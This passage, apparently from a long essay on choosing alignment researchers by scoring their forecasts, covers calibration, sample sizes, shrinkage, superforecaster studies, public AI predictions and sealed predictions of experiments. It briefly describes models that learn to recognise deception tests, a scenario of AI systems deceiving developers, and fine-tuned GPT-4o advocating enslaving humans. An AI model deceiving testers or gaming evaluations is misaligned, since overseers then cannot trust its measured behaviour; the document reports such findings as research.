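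Ten questions are also too few to show that Dan is overconfident. Someone whose 95% and 5% forecasts were perfectly calibrated would still get two or more of ten wrong about 9% of the time. When the record is short, the result can depend on how the selector groups the forecasts. According to *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), statisticians agree on what the three parts mean but still debate their exact form.

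### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

A selector who tested only calibration would prefer Carla. Candidates could also manipulate such a test. Suppose a candidate gave ten events a 70% chance and nine of them happened, which makes the candidate look underconfident. The candidate could then give 70% to three things that certainly won't happen and finish with 9 out of 13, or 69%. This trick would worsen the candidate's Brier score, because each of those three forecasts adds a squared error of 0.49, while an honest 0% would add none.

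Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved a much more general result in 1998. As *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) explains, someone who knows nothing about the subject can pass a calibration test in the long run, whatever happens, by choosing forecasts with the help of a random device.

Testing several people together makes this much harder. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes cross-calibration, a method by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart that checks each person's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts the group gives. On the five questions where Dan said 95%, Carla said 50% and four of the events happened, so her forecast was 30 points too low. On the five where he said 5%, she again said 50% and only one happened, so hers was 30 points too high. These errors cancel in an ordinary calibration test, but cross-calibration detects them. Feinberg and Stewart proved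 that someone who knows the true probabilities always passes, and that someone ignorant can pass alongside such a person only in rare cases. Their proof assumes an infinitely long record of forecasts, and a selector can't be sure that any candidate knows the true probabilities. But if all forty candidates answer the same questions, the selector can make this comparison without any extra testing.

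### How many questions a record needs

Because the Brier score squares errors, large differences in ability have small effects on it. Someone whose probabilities are typically off by 20 percentage points will score only about 0.03 worse on average than someone whose probabilities are off by 10. Luck can easily change the score on a single question by more than that.

Suppose two researchers answer the same questions, their average scores differ by 0.03, and the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. After n questions, the standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is 0.15/√n. By convention, researchers start to take a gap seriously at 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good people would differ by that much only 5% of the time. The number of questions needed to reach that point is

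n = (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.03)² ≈ 96

Even if the true gap is 0.03, the gap observed over 96 questions will fall below the threshold about half the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for a test that is more likely to find a real difference. For an 80% chance of finding it (80% power), the selector adds 0.84 to the 1.96.

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.03² ≈ 196

The standard deviation of 0.15 is plausible for two people whose forecasts typically differ by 15 points. Niall MacKay's *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that luck in the outcomes can't add more variation per question than the typical difference between the two sets of forecasts. If the standard deviation were 0.2, the researchers would need about 171 and 349 questions instead.

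Yes-or-no verdicts need longer records because they contain less information. If two judges make independent mistakes and one is right 70% of the time and the other 60%, it takes about 173 questions for the expected difference in their scores to reach 1.96 standard errors, and 353 for 80% power. At 15 minutes a question, even 196 questions would take each candidate 49 hours. A selector could give everyone a shorter test and the best fifteen a longer one, scoring the second separately because luck helped some people through the first.

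Both researchers should answer the same questions. If they find the same questions hard, that shared difficulty cancels out when the selector subtracts one score from the other. In Miller's example, where the scores of two AI models have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance of the difference between the scores by a third.

Most informal records are much too short to separate skill from luck. MacKay won his department's prediction tournament for the 2010 football World Cup, which had 64 matches, by a margin of 0.002. He estimates that a margin of about 0.02 would have been convincing and concludes that he was probably lucky.

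### The best of forty short records

Luck is a bigger problem when choosing the best from a large group than when comparing two people. David Aldous's *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) simulates a tournament of 100 questions and 300 contestants whose typical errors range evenly from 0 to 30 points. In the simulations, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate one never won.

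The best contestants gave almost identical answers, so their scores were almost identical. Less accurate contestants strayed from the true probabilities in many directions, and a few happened to stray towards what occurred. For example, on 100 fair coin tosses, a perfect forecaster says 50% each time and scores exactly 0.25, while someone who randomly says 40% or 60% has about a 15% chance of a better score. The effect weakened when Aldous made even the best contestants somewhat inaccurate, as alignment researchers surely are. He also warns that real contestants tend to make similar errors because they share evidence, while his contestants' errors were independent.

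With 40 candidates and 25 questions, luck alone can make the top scorer look impressive. Suppose all 40 are equally good, and a candidate's score relative to the group average varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.15 per question. After 25 questions, the standard deviation of each candidate's average is 0.03, and the best of the 40 will lead the group average by about 0.065.

Suppose now that the candidates do differ in ability, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in their long-run scores. The leader will typically be about 0.078 ahead of the average, but only part of that lead is skill. To estimate how much, the selector moves the score towards the group average, which statisticians call shrinkage. If skill and luck both follow bell curves, the share of the lead to keep is

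skill variance / (skill variance + luck variance) = 0.02² / (0.02² + 0.03²) ≈ 31%

The leader's true advantage is therefore probably about 0.024. On average, the truly best candidate of the forty would be 0.043 ahead.

| Questions answered | Standard deviation due to luck | Share of the lead to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.047 | 15% |
| 25 | 0.030 | 31% |
| 100 | 0.015 | 64% |
| 400 | 0.0075 | 88% |

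Shrinkage can change the ranking when records differ in length. Suppose one candidate beats the average by 0.08 over 20 questions, and another beats it by 0.04 over 200. After shrinkage, their estimated leads are 0.021 and 0.031, so the selector should prefer the second. When everyone has answered the same questions, shrinkage mostly preserves the order, but it keeps the selector from treating the leader's skill as proven. It can still change the order if the selector estimates luck separately for each person, since bold forecasters' scores vary more. That would help with the problem in Aldous's simulation.

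The selector doesn't know the skill variance, but can estimate it by subtracting the luck variance from the observed variance of the forty scores. If the observed variance is no larger than luck would produce, the test gives no reason to prefer anyone. Forty scores give only a rough estimate. In the example with 25 questions, the selector could easily estimate the standard deviation of skill at 0.01 or 0.026 when it is actually 0.02.

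Selecting the top few also weakens the incentive to be honest. A proper score encourages honest answers from people who want a good average score, but a candidate who wants one of five places on a panel may do better by exaggerating their confidence. A mediocre candidate who answers honestly will probably finish in the middle, but exaggerating gives them some chance of finishing near the top. Leaders are tempted to be too cautious instead. Near the end of the 2010 tournament, MacKay submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, to protect his lead. He recommends that everyone submit all their forecasts before the first result arrives. This stops people adjusting their answers to their position, but a weak candidate could still exaggerate from the start. Selectors can reduce that temptation by not choosing on score alone.

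### Self-chosen questions and unequal difficulty

Candidates chose the questions for the public predictions they have already made. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that someone who wants a low average Brier score should skip certain questions even if they know the exact probabilities. A forecaster with an average of 0.16 can expect to worsen it by answering any question with a true probability between 20% and 80%. An alignment researcher could get an excellent average by predicting only that well-known effects will appear again in the next model.

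Measuring people against the crowd doesn't remove the problem. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows it won't happen, the forecaster can improve on the crowd only slightly, and answering may lower their average lead. Adding up the leads instead of averaging them removes the incentive to skip such questions, but it rewards copying the crowd. The crowd's average forecast scores at least as well as its members do on average, so someone who knows nothing can gain by copying it on every question.

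Which questions a candidate chooses to answer can indicate skill. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) found in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* that good forecasters answer more questions than bad ones, and that a statistical model can use this to estimate ability better. Requiring every candidate to answer every question removes this clue, but it makes their scores easier to compare, which probably matters more.

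Differences in question difficulty can mislead a selector even when nobody chose their questions strategically. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with 50 toss-up questions and 50 questions about rare events that happen 5% of the time. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% on the toss-ups, and scores 0.125. Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but improves the toss-up score from 0.25 to 0.15, and scores about 0.1 overall. The second has the better (lower) score, but a panel that has to spot rare safety failures would want the first. The selector should look at scores on rare events separately.

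Several corrections compare forecasters with others who answered the same question. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which evaluates AI forecasters, subtracts each question's average Brier score. Suppose one candidate scores 0.05 on questions where others average 0.04, and another scores 0.20 where others average 0.26. The first has the better raw score, but the second does better by this measure. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses the crowd's median forecast at the time the person answered, so nobody gains just by waiting for more news. ForecastBench, a test for AI forecasters, uses a statistical estimate of each question's difficulty. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), ForecastBench ranked systems by an adjusted Brier score until March 2026, then switched to an index calculated from the same adjusted scores.

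These corrections work only if comparable people answered each question. A candidate will look worse if their questions attracted the best forecasters than if they attracted amateurs. Another approach divides a person's improvement over a simple reference forecast by the largest possible improvement, but Gneiting and Raftery show that the resulting score is generally not proper. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from different sets of questions. A selector should therefore base the main comparison on questions that all candidates answered.

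The shared questions also have to test the ability panel members mostly need, which is judging well with the same information as everyone else. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the difficulty of doing this from the difficulty of finding better information. A selector can isolate judgment by giving everyone the same papers and time, and by leaving out questions so easy or so hard that everyone scores alike.

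### Vague, related and missing predictions

Suppose a researcher wrote in 2022 that deception was "likely to become a serious problem" in more capable models. If the prediction fails, a grader who reads "likely" as 60% would give it a Brier score of 0.36, while one who reads it as 90% would give it 0.81. The grader must also decide what counts as a serious problem, usually while knowing what happened and who made the claim. If three claims out of ten are this vague, a generous grader might count eight successes where a strict one counts five.

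For new predictions, the selector can specify in advance the measurement, the threshold, the deadline, who decides, and what happens if nobody runs the experiment. But precise criteria can miss what the selector cares about. Whether a model lies in more than 10% of trials on a particular test is easy to settle, but the answer may be weak evidence of whether the model would deceive its developers. For old predictions, the selector can have two people separately assign a probability to each written prediction, without knowing who wrote it. These probabilities will still be weaker evidence than one the forecaster gave at the time.

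Related questions make a researcher's track record look longer than it is. A researcher who correctly guessed in 2020 that language models would improve quickly may have been right about thirty later developments because of that one guess. If a test has 100 questions, ten about each of ten experiments, and scores on questions about the same experiment have a correlation of 0.5, the test gives only about as much information as 18 independent questions. Miller found a similar problem in a reading test for AI models that asks several questions about each passage. The correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent, so the test was only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. The selector can spread the questions across many experiments and calculate the standard error from the average score on each experiment.

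Leaving out failures can make a record look much better than it is. Suppose a researcher makes 50 predictions, gets 30 right, and later mentions all the successes but only 5 of the 20 mistakes. Readers will see 30 correct predictions out of 35, or 86%, when the true rate is 60%. A dated list that the researcher can't edit prevents this, as long as the selector counts everything on it.

Laboratories can cause the same distortion by withholding results. Suppose 20 safety experiments give ten reassuring results and ten alarming ones. If the laboratory publishes all ten reassuring results but only four of the alarming ones, a candidate who gave every experiment a 70% chance of a reassuring result will look well calibrated, because 71% of the published results are reassuring, compared with 50% of all the results. The selector can prevent this by getting the laboratory to agree, before any experiment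 starts, to report every outcome to whoever scores the predictions.

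## What forecasting records show about judgment

Scoring people's predictions helps identify those with reliable judgment only if the people who do well on one set of questions also do well on the next. Psychologists have tested this most thoroughly in world politics, where many questions are resolved within months and thousands of volunteers will answer them.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues) describes how five university groups competed to recruit forecasters, collect their predictions and combine them. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won.

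*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, by Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Impacts, summarises the project's design. Thousands of online volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of events, most of them between a month and a year away. For example, they estimated the chance that a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The organisers chose questions to which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, so nobody could do well just by giving absurd events a low probability. They paid volunteers up to $250 a season regardless of accuracy. They also ran experiments during the tournament, giving some volunteers an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning and putting some into teams.

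After each season the project took the most accurate 2% of forecasters, called them superforecasters, and put them in elite teams for the next season. AI Impacts reports that about 70% kept their status from one year to the next. If their scores had been luck, most would have fallen back towards the average. Superforecasters predicting events 300 days ahead were also more accurate than ordinary volunteers predicting events 100 days ahead.

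The 70% figure overstates how well a selector could spot talent, because once the project had identified the superforecasters, it had them work with other excellent forecasters, and they knew they belonged to an elite. Mellers (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, concludes that they were "partly discovered and partly created".

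A cleaner test uses people who worked alone. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) randomly split the questions answered by each of 515 such forecasters from the project into two halves of about 21 questions each. The correlation between forecasters' scores on the two halves was 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

A correlation of 0.74 means that a selector should keep about 74% of a leader's advantage after 21 questions, compared with 31% after 25 in the example of the forty researchers. The percentages differ mostly because volunteers recruited over the internet range from careless to excellent, while forty experienced researchers probably differ much less. Even a short record is therefore enough to tell many of the volunteers apart.

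The correlation also falls with time. Forecasters' ranks on the project's leaderboards correlated at only 0.37 and 0.44 from one season to the next. AI Impacts gives a higher year-to-year figure of 0.65 for all forecasters, from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*. Atanasov and Himmelstein settle on about 0.45, which is the safer figure to use when choosing a panel that will serve for years.

Effort accounts for part of the persistent difference between forecasters. They could revise their answers until a question closed, and some revised much more often than others. Scores on last forecasts correlated at 0.83 between the two halves, compared with 0.68 for first forecasts. In 2024, Hauenstein and colleagues reanalysed the project's data and argued that some forecasters looked better than they were because they could choose their questions and when to answer them. Mellers sets out their objection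 in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*. The objection is fair, but it can't explain everything, because some people's first forecasts were also consistently better than others'. Giving everyone the same questions and the same deadline removes the problem.

The project also suggests that calibration deserves less weight than discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's data, a person's discrimination on one half of the questions correlated at 0.57 with their accuracy on the other half, compared with 0.36 for calibration. Most of the forecasters were fairly well calibrated, and the best stood out by their discrimination.

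### Predicting accuracy before a record exists

Few alignment researchers have forecasting records of any length, so a selector would want a quicker sign of forecasting skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected 89 correlations from 16 publications, then compared the main measures on data from the Good Judgment Project. The table gives some of the results. Its last column illustrates how far above average, in standard deviations, the later forecasts of five people would be if a selector picked them as the top five of forty on that measure alone. This assumes bell-curve distributions.

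| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Average lead of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions in the same period | 0.74 | 1.2 |
| Accuracy in the previous season | about 0.45 | 0.7 |
| Revising forecasts in small steps | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning tests | 0.27 | 0.4 |
| Active open-mindedness | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Advanced degree | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | 0.0 |

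The reasoning tests included number problems, puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, and visual patterns to complete. Active open-mindedness, measured by questionnaire, is the tendency to look for evidence against one's own opinions. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.15 in one season of a later tournament and zero in the next. People can easily see which answers make them look good, so Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest watching what people do instead. Someone who wants open-minded forecasters can check how often they revise their forecasts.

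Thinking style, another well-known sign of good judgment, failed in the same way. In a 2005 study of political experts, Tetlock found that "foxes", who draw on many perspectives, were better calibrated than "hedgehogs", who see the world through one big idea. But the fox-hedgehog questionnaire predicted almost nothing among the Good Judgment Project's volunteers. It may still work for alignment researchers, who are experts like the people Tetlock studied. However, candidates who have read about foxes will know which answers to give.

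The results on expertise give the least support to selecting researchers from their CVs. People's ratings of their own expertise were extremely stable across sets of questions but had no relationship with accuracy. Studies of forecasts about medical research found a correlation of either zero or 0.15 between accuracy and the h-index, a count of a scientist's well-cited papers. In one of these studies, physicians who had worked on a clinical trial predicted its outcome slightly less accurately than outside observers, though the gap could have been due to chance. Among the experts Tetlock studied, the more famous ones were more overconfident. Knowledge tests predicted accuracy somewhat better, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.20 for political knowledge.

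More recent tests seem to predict forecasting accuracy far better. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave 170 people recruited on Facebook a set of cognitive tests and 15 forecasting questions. The best single summary of the test scores correlated 0.71 with forecasting accuracy. In a second study with 1,194 people and 36 questions, the correlation was 0.67. One of the most useful tests takes two or three minutes and measures denominator neglect, the mistake of treating 9 in 100 as more likely than 1 in 10 because 9 is bigger than 1. The full set took about 103 minutes, and a simple average of its scores correlated 0.70 with accuracy. A 17-minute selection of the tests reached 0.61.

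The same project produced *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, which takes an hour and adds real forecasting questions to the cognitive ones. Its abstract reports that the test explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy, or a correlation of about 0.87. Sensitivity to base rates and skill at updating on evidence predicted accuracy even after controlling for general intelligence. Telling the Future's *The forecasting proficiency test*, a blog post by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, describes an earlier version in which the cognitive tasks alone explained roughly 40% of the variance.

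Much of the gap between 0.27 and 0.67 probably comes from who took the tests. A correlation shrinks when the people tested are alike. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the example of a tournament that admits only people with an IQ above 140, where IQ would predict little. If r is the correlation in the general population, and u is the spread of test scores in the selected group divided by the spread in the population, the correlation in the group is roughly

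r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of 0.67 in the population would fall to 0.29 in a group whose scores were only a third as spread out. That is close to the correlation found for reasoning tests among the project's volunteers, who had chosen to spend their spare time on forecasting. Alignment researchers have passed through universities and competitive hiring, so their scores may be no more spread out than the volunteers'.

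Selectors need to tell strong candidates apart, but Merkle and colleagues found that most of their tests gave more information about people below the average than above it. A selector who required a score above the 75th percentile on *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* would turn away a third of known superforecasters. An hour-long test can show that a candidate handles probabilities badly, but it can't rank the forty who remain. Reasoning scores didn't help Atanasov and Himmelstein much here either. Once they had people's accuracy on half the questions, those scores added nothing to their best prediction of accuracy on the rest.

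### Superforecasters and experts on AI

The Good Judgment Project's questions were about politics and economics, whereas a panel would judge alignment research. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit Tetlock helped found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people, a little over half of them superforecasters and the rest mostly experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. They estimated the chance of various catastrophes by 2100, then spent months exchanging arguments in teams, with rewards for persuading one another.

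The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. A selector's view of the danger would therefore depend heavily on whether they trusted proven forecasters or experts in the subject.

The tournament also included questions that would settle within a few years, and the institute checked them in 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given about a 2% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians, and the experts had given about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The experts had also given higher probabilities than the superforecasters to the results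 AI systems later achieved on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

If the selector had thought the two groups equally likely to understand the pace of AI, the gap of 2% against 9% should move the odds to more than four to one in the experts' favour. The other AI questions add less evidence than they seem to, because they are closely related. Across all subjects, neither group was clearly more accurate.

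Participants who gave high chances of AI catastrophe were neither more nor less accurate on the settled short-run questions than those who gave low ones, so scoring near-term predictions did not show whose view of the long-term danger to trust. This may be because most of the settled questions had nothing to do with AI, and those that did were about how fast systems would improve. Two people can agree that AI systems will soon do excellent mathematics and disagree about whether their developers will be able to control them.

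Such records could still separate the two camps if the questions were closer to their disagreement, such as how often models deceive the people testing them, or whether a training method that makes small models honest still works on larger ones. The tournament didn't ask forecasters enough questions like these for the institute to tell.

### The public records of people in the field

Some alignment researchers have made public predictions for years, and their colleagues use those predictions when deciding whom to believe. The best-known ones are about the speed of AI progress.

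Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the field's most influential thinkers, debated in 2021 whether AI would transform the world gradually or abruptly. Christiano expected a fairly smooth acceleration that people would see coming, while Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps. They looked for a question on which their views gave different predictions, and settled on whether an AI system could win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano published the terms in early 2022. The winner would get one bit of credit, which is the strength of evidence from an event that one person thought twice as likely as the other did.

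Yudkowsky won when systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the olympiad's gold standard in July 2025. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, and former medallists graded OpenAI's. The terms were precise enough that the outcome needed little interpretation, which is rare. But Yudkowsky's probability was only about twice Christiano's, so the result is weak evidence, and only about the matter the question tested. With forecasts of exactly 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky, their Brier scores would be 0.85 and 0.71, both very poor, because each thought the event unlikely. Christiano had also given less than a 4% chance to an AI system solving the contest's hardest problem, and neither system solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest that year.

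A wager tests one prediction that both people chose. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, tried to judge Yudkowsky's whole career. In his June 2022 essay, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he argued that people in the field gave Yudkowsky's pessimism too much weight, and he listed dramatic predictions that had failed. In 1999, Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001, he had thought his own small team might build an AI system more capable than people, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also pointed to a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky had argued that one small project might suddenly overtake the rest of the world without vast computing power.

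The first two predictions were plainly wrong. Critics replied that Yudkowsky had been about 20 when he made them and had since disowned them, and that Garfinkel had chosen unfavourable examples. Garfinkel was open about looking for reasons to defer less. This kind of assessment can show that someone was once badly overconfident, but it can't give their success rate, because nobody has counted the predictions Garfinkel left out. It would be more informative if Hanson, Christiano and others were assessed the same way.

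The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky shows how hard such grading is, because neither man gave probabilities for a specific event by a specific date. Each side can therefore find support in what followed. The systems that now lead the field needed enormous amounts of computing power, which counts against Yudkowsky. But in 2017, after AlphaGo Zero had taught itself within days to play Go better than any person, he argued that events had gone even further in his direction than he had predicted.

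Kokotajlo's record is more encouraging, though it has a similar weakness. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI progress in which companies sell chatbots built on ever larger language models, connect them to tools and to one another, and offer them as everyday assistants by 2026. Many readers now regard it as remarkably accurate in outline, but some details were wrong. For example, the story had AI matching expert human players at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, while Meta announced a system in November 2022 that ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league.

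Kokotajlo gave no probabilities in his 2021 story, so grading it depends on what a reader counts as a prediction and how much weight each one gets. The story is also famous partly because it turned out well, while other forecasts from that year have been forgotten. Even so, a long and specific account that mostly matches events is hard to produce by luck, and he seems to deserve real credit for understanding where language models were heading.

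In April 2025, Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and three others published *AI 2027*, a more detailed scenario with numerical predictions. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, and some of them deceive their developers. The team graded the first part themselves in February 2026. They estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, an event the scenario places two years after publication would happen after about three. They had expected AI agents to score 85% on a standard programming test by the middle of 2025, for example, but the best result was about 75%. They judged that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule.

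Authors who grade themselves have an interest in the result, but these gave enough figures for others to redo the calculation, and they reported that they had predicted faster progress than occurred. The grade does not yet cover the part of the scenario that matters most for alignment. A reader can check a programming score in a minute, but the scenario doesn't reach the questions of whether advanced AI systems will deceive the people who train them, and whether researchers would notice, until its later years.

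Forecasting records on AI mostly concern how quickly AI systems gain abilities. Someone could have predicted every benchmark result since 2021 and still be a poor judge of whether an experiment on deceptive models supports its conclusion. A good record on the pace of AI is some evidence of understanding how the systems work, which an evaluator needs, but it is far from enough to show that the person evaluates research well.

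### A general skill or a local one

The weight a selector should give these records depends on how well good judgment transfers from one subject to another. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* asks whether people who are right on one controversial question tend to be right on unrelated ones. If so, someone who knows no economics could judge which economists to trust by checking which of them had been right about a disputed question in archaeology, such as when people first settled the Americas.

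The essay raises several difficulties. People who always agree with experts will be right about most things without any special skill, so the test should count only cases where someone departs from the consensus. A general skill might also just be intelligence or education. And the pattern might come entirely from people with delusions, who are wrong about everything at once, in which case it would not appear among reasonable people. This last difficulty is the most serious for a selector, because all forty candidates are reasonable people.

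The Good Judgment Project gives some support to the idea that forecasting is a general skill. The researchers scored each forecaster separately by region, type of question and how far ahead the event was. Forecasters who scored well on one kind of question tended to score well on the others, and one underlying factor accounted for a large share of the differences between people. Some of the best forecasters had little background in the subject, including a pharmacist who said she knew little about international affairs.

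But all of these questions were about world events within about a year, and a skilled amateur could read up on any of them. Tetlock's earlier study of political experts allows a stricter comparison, between their forecasts inside and outside their specialty. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that the two correlated at 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination. Some skill carried over, but discrimination in one area explained only about a tenth of the variation between experts in the other. The same study found correlations of 0.53 and 0.44 between short-range and long-range forecasts. AI Impacts quotes Tetlock as saying that the accuracy of expert predictions declined towards chance five years out, so the long-range comparison can't cover the time horizons that matter most for AI.

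The results on AI progress support the same conclusion. Around 2015, the *Slate Star Codex* essay raised the question of whether superforecasters would also beat experts on industry trends or science. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted AI benchmark results less accurately than the experts did. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened in the past, which works well for elections and border disputes but underestimates a technology that improves faster than its history suggests. The experts knew more about what was coming, but their forecasts were also far too cautious.

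The most plausible reading of these records is that a modest general skill exists, consisting largely of handling probabilities sensibly, revising one's views often and by small amounts, and reasoning well. Most of it can be taught or easily tested. Among people who already have this skill, subject knowledge matters more, and neither a doctorate nor confidence shows that someone has the relevant kind. A superforecaster with no background in machine learning might help a panel by noticing that a claim is overconfident, but miss that the model in the experiment could detect that it was being tested.

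Forecasting also differs from evaluating in ways that tournament correlations can't measure. Tournament organisers choose the questions, and each one has an answer that will arrive by a known date. A panel member reading a report has to work out what to ask, because nobody has pointed out its flaw. Forecasting is most like that work when forecasters see the design of a particular experiment and predict its result.

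## Predicting experimental results before they are known

In a sealed prediction, a person reads an experiment's design and states what they expect it to show before they can learn the result. This resembles a panel member's work more than election forecasting does. Following the news doesn't help much, so the forecaster has to reason from the design about what the training would teach the model, whether the model could tell it was being tested, and whether the measurement would detect the effect. Many experiments finish within weeks, so a selector can collect results faster than in a tournament on world politics.

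Researchers also use their ability to predict results when they decide which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of research taste in AI systems, includes a prediction test because a researcher who can predict an experiment's result can skip it and use the computing power for experiments whose results are uncertain.

A candidate can predict a result correctly but misjudge what it shows. For example, they might predict that a training method will lower a model's score on a deception test, but fail to notice that the model has only learned to recognise the test. The selector can check for this by asking whether the improvement would last if the experimenters removed the clue that let the model recognise the test. A candidate who trusts the original result should say yes, and one who has spotted the flaw should say no. Selectors can probably learn more by asking about control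 experiments like this one than by asking about headline results.

### Running a sealed prediction

1. The organiser describes the design: the model, the training data, the test, the number of trials, and how graders decide what counts as deception or any other behaviour. The description leaves out anything that hints at the result, including the title of the paper.
2. The organiser lists possible results. If the experiment has already finished, the real result goes on the list among plausible alternatives. People who don't know the real result should write the alternatives, because otherwise it may stand out as the strangest or most specific item.
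3. Each candidate, working alone, gives every item a probability and writes a sentence or two of reasons. An outsider keeps dated copies that nobody can change.
4. The laboratory runs the experiment or reveals the result. Someone else checks that the experimenters carried out the design the candidates read.
5. The organiser scores the probabilities with a proper scoring rule.

The check in the fourth step prevents a candidate from losing credit because of a programming error. For its prediction test, *TasteVal* had an AI model read the report on each experiment and remove any experiment that the coding system had not implemented properly. A surprising result can also be a fluke, so the selector should wait for a second run before giving it much weight. The test should also cover many experiments, because extra questions about the same one add little information.

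*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses an automated version of this procedure. An AI judge commits to a list of predictions from a dataset, then sees the behaviour in question and rates its own surprise from 0 to 1. If every prediction missed, the judge also has to consider whether the evidence in the dataset was weak or the judge overlooked strong evidence. That is a good question for human candidates too, but somebody else should grade the answer, since a person who has just learned a result is a poor judge of how surprising it was.

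### The emergent misalignment survey

The best-known sealed prediction in alignment concerns a result from *Emergent Misalignment*, published in February 2025. Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 short examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant wrote code with a security hole, without mentioning it. When they then asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or expressed admiration for Nazis. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o.

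Several control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models showed no misalignment when trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when users had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. A model trained to accept harmful requests behaved quite differently from the insecure-code model. Training on sequences full of numbers with bad associations, such as 666, did produce some misalignment.

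The team had not predicted the result either, according to Jan Betley's account in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On Emergent Misalignment*. They had trained the insecure-code models for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own behaviour. When asked to rate their alignment with human values, these models gave themselves low scores, so the researchers checked whether the scores were accurate.

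Before publishing their work on emergent misalignment, the team showed researchers who didn't know the results a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. According to Owain Evans, who worked on the paper, the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, he called this "a little survey" and said he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect.

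The survey is good evidence that the result surprised researchers in the field, but it doesn't identify which of them have good judgment. Respondents rated how surprising each result would be, and those ratings can't be scored the way probabilities can. The survey also covered only one group of related experiments, so even someone who expected all the results would have shown little more than one good insight.

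### People who said they had expected it

After the paper came out, several people on Twitter said the result was obvious. One wrote that training a model to undermine human interests in one area should lead to broader misalignment. Evans replied that the researchers in the survey had not expected it. The critic accepted this and said he disagreed with those researchers.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that one would have predicted it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. People who were told an ending rated it as more likely than people who were told none, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it, and they were largely unaware of the influence. Two years later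 he and Paul Slovic found a similar effect with descriptions of scientific studies, which weakened when they asked people to explain how the study could have turned out differently. A dated prediction is far better evidence than a candidate's memory, but a selector who has to rely on memory can ask the candidate how the result could have turned out differently.

Colin Fraser, a commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that he had predicted the result and was still surprised by it. He had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. Mowshowitz called this correct but gave it little credit, because it fits so many possible results. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would not have predicted the result, though his pessimism about AI might have led people to expect him to claim that he had.

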